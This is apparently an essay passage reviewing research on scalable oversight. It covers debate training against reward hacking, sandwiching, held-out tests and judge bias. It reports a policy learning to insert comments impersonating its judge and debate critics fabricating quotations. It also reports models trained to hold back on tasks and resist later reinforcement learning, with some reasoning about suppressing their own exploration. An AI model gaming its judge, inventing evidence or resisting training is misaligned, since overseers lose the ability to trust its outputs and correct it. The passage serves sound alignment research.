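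The best experimental evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In two setups, they used the correct answers only to evaluate the judge. The judge saw just the solution in the first setup, and in the second it also saw a short critique by a second debater, whose reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. In a third run, they used the correct answers as the reward, to show what was possible.

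Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness declined steadily. A growing share of right answers can't explain the later part of that decline, because accuracy was falling too. With a critic, the correlation persisted for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the 72.6% peak without a critic.

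This is the measurement the correlation premise needs, made on the policy as it changed. It supports debate, with some reservations. The protocol was simpler than the theorem's. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces this kind of hacking by default. With a weakened judge, the critic made up quotations. The accuracy measure also covered only final answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

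Researchers have also tested the premise that models won't resist training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to hold back on selected tasks and found that the models could resist later reinforcement learning on those tasks while doing well on related ones. Leading models sometimes reasoned about suppressing their own exploration when they had enough information about their training. These results don't show that any model has resisted training unprompted, but the safety case can't assume that none will.

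The safety case relies on a model that simulates human judges. If the difference described in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds generally, such a model may be a poor substitute for them.

Funding has also grown. In February 2026 UK AISI announced 60 projects under its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit with a grant of up to $160 million to make alignment more certain or find out why it is hard.

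### When there is no trusted judge

All of these measurements compare the verifier with a better judge. A sceptic can object that a developer who had a better judge would use it as the reward, so the measurements are available only where nobody needs them. Adding another judge to check the better one doesn't solve the problem, because the added judge would need checking too.

Experts could not have graded all of the about 5.3 million responses used in R1-Zero's training run, but they could have graded a sample. At half an hour each, 3,000 responses, less than 0.06% of the total, would take 1,500 hours, which is a lot of work but affordable for a large developer. Sampling solves the problem when experts are reliable but slow, though not when they can't recognize a right answer even with plenty of time, and a sample of this size still misses rare errors. A model could do some of the grading,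 but Zhang cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

Another option is to use tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues hid the answers during training and used them afterwards to see whether the judge had been fooled. UK AISI suggests a similar test called sandwiching, in which people with limited expertise supervise a model and experts then check how well they did. The results may not carry over to other tasks. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily check may be unusually favourable to these methods and so hide the ways they fail. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to detect where no calculation can settle the matter.

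Stricter held-out tests don't need a judge who understands everything, because a program can run a hundred tests as easily as three. They work best when a developer can specify in advance what a correct response must do. But they can also be wrong, as Zhang found, and they miss anything about the task that their designers overlooked.

Developers also can't count on a stronger model to replace the judge. In an exploratory study, Zhang asked leading models to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the correct program higher 89% of the time when a small model had written the programs, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself (guessing would give 50%). The two sets of programs differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the model favours its own work. A different model did about as badly on the programs DeepSeek-V4-Pro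 had written, which suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to see.

Zhang recommends using judges that are likely to make different mistakes, including people, and relying as far as possible on checks that need no judgement, such as rerunning a calculation. Varying the judges can help only so much if they are all models, since nine judges were found to be worth about two votes. Researchers at UK AISI are trying to weaken the premise that judges have no systematic bias. They assume instead that judges are wrong on some unknown but small fraction of questions, and they look for debate rules under which the result is "uncertain" whenever errors on that fraction could change the verdict. Developers would then need evidence only about how large the fraction is, not about which questions it contains.
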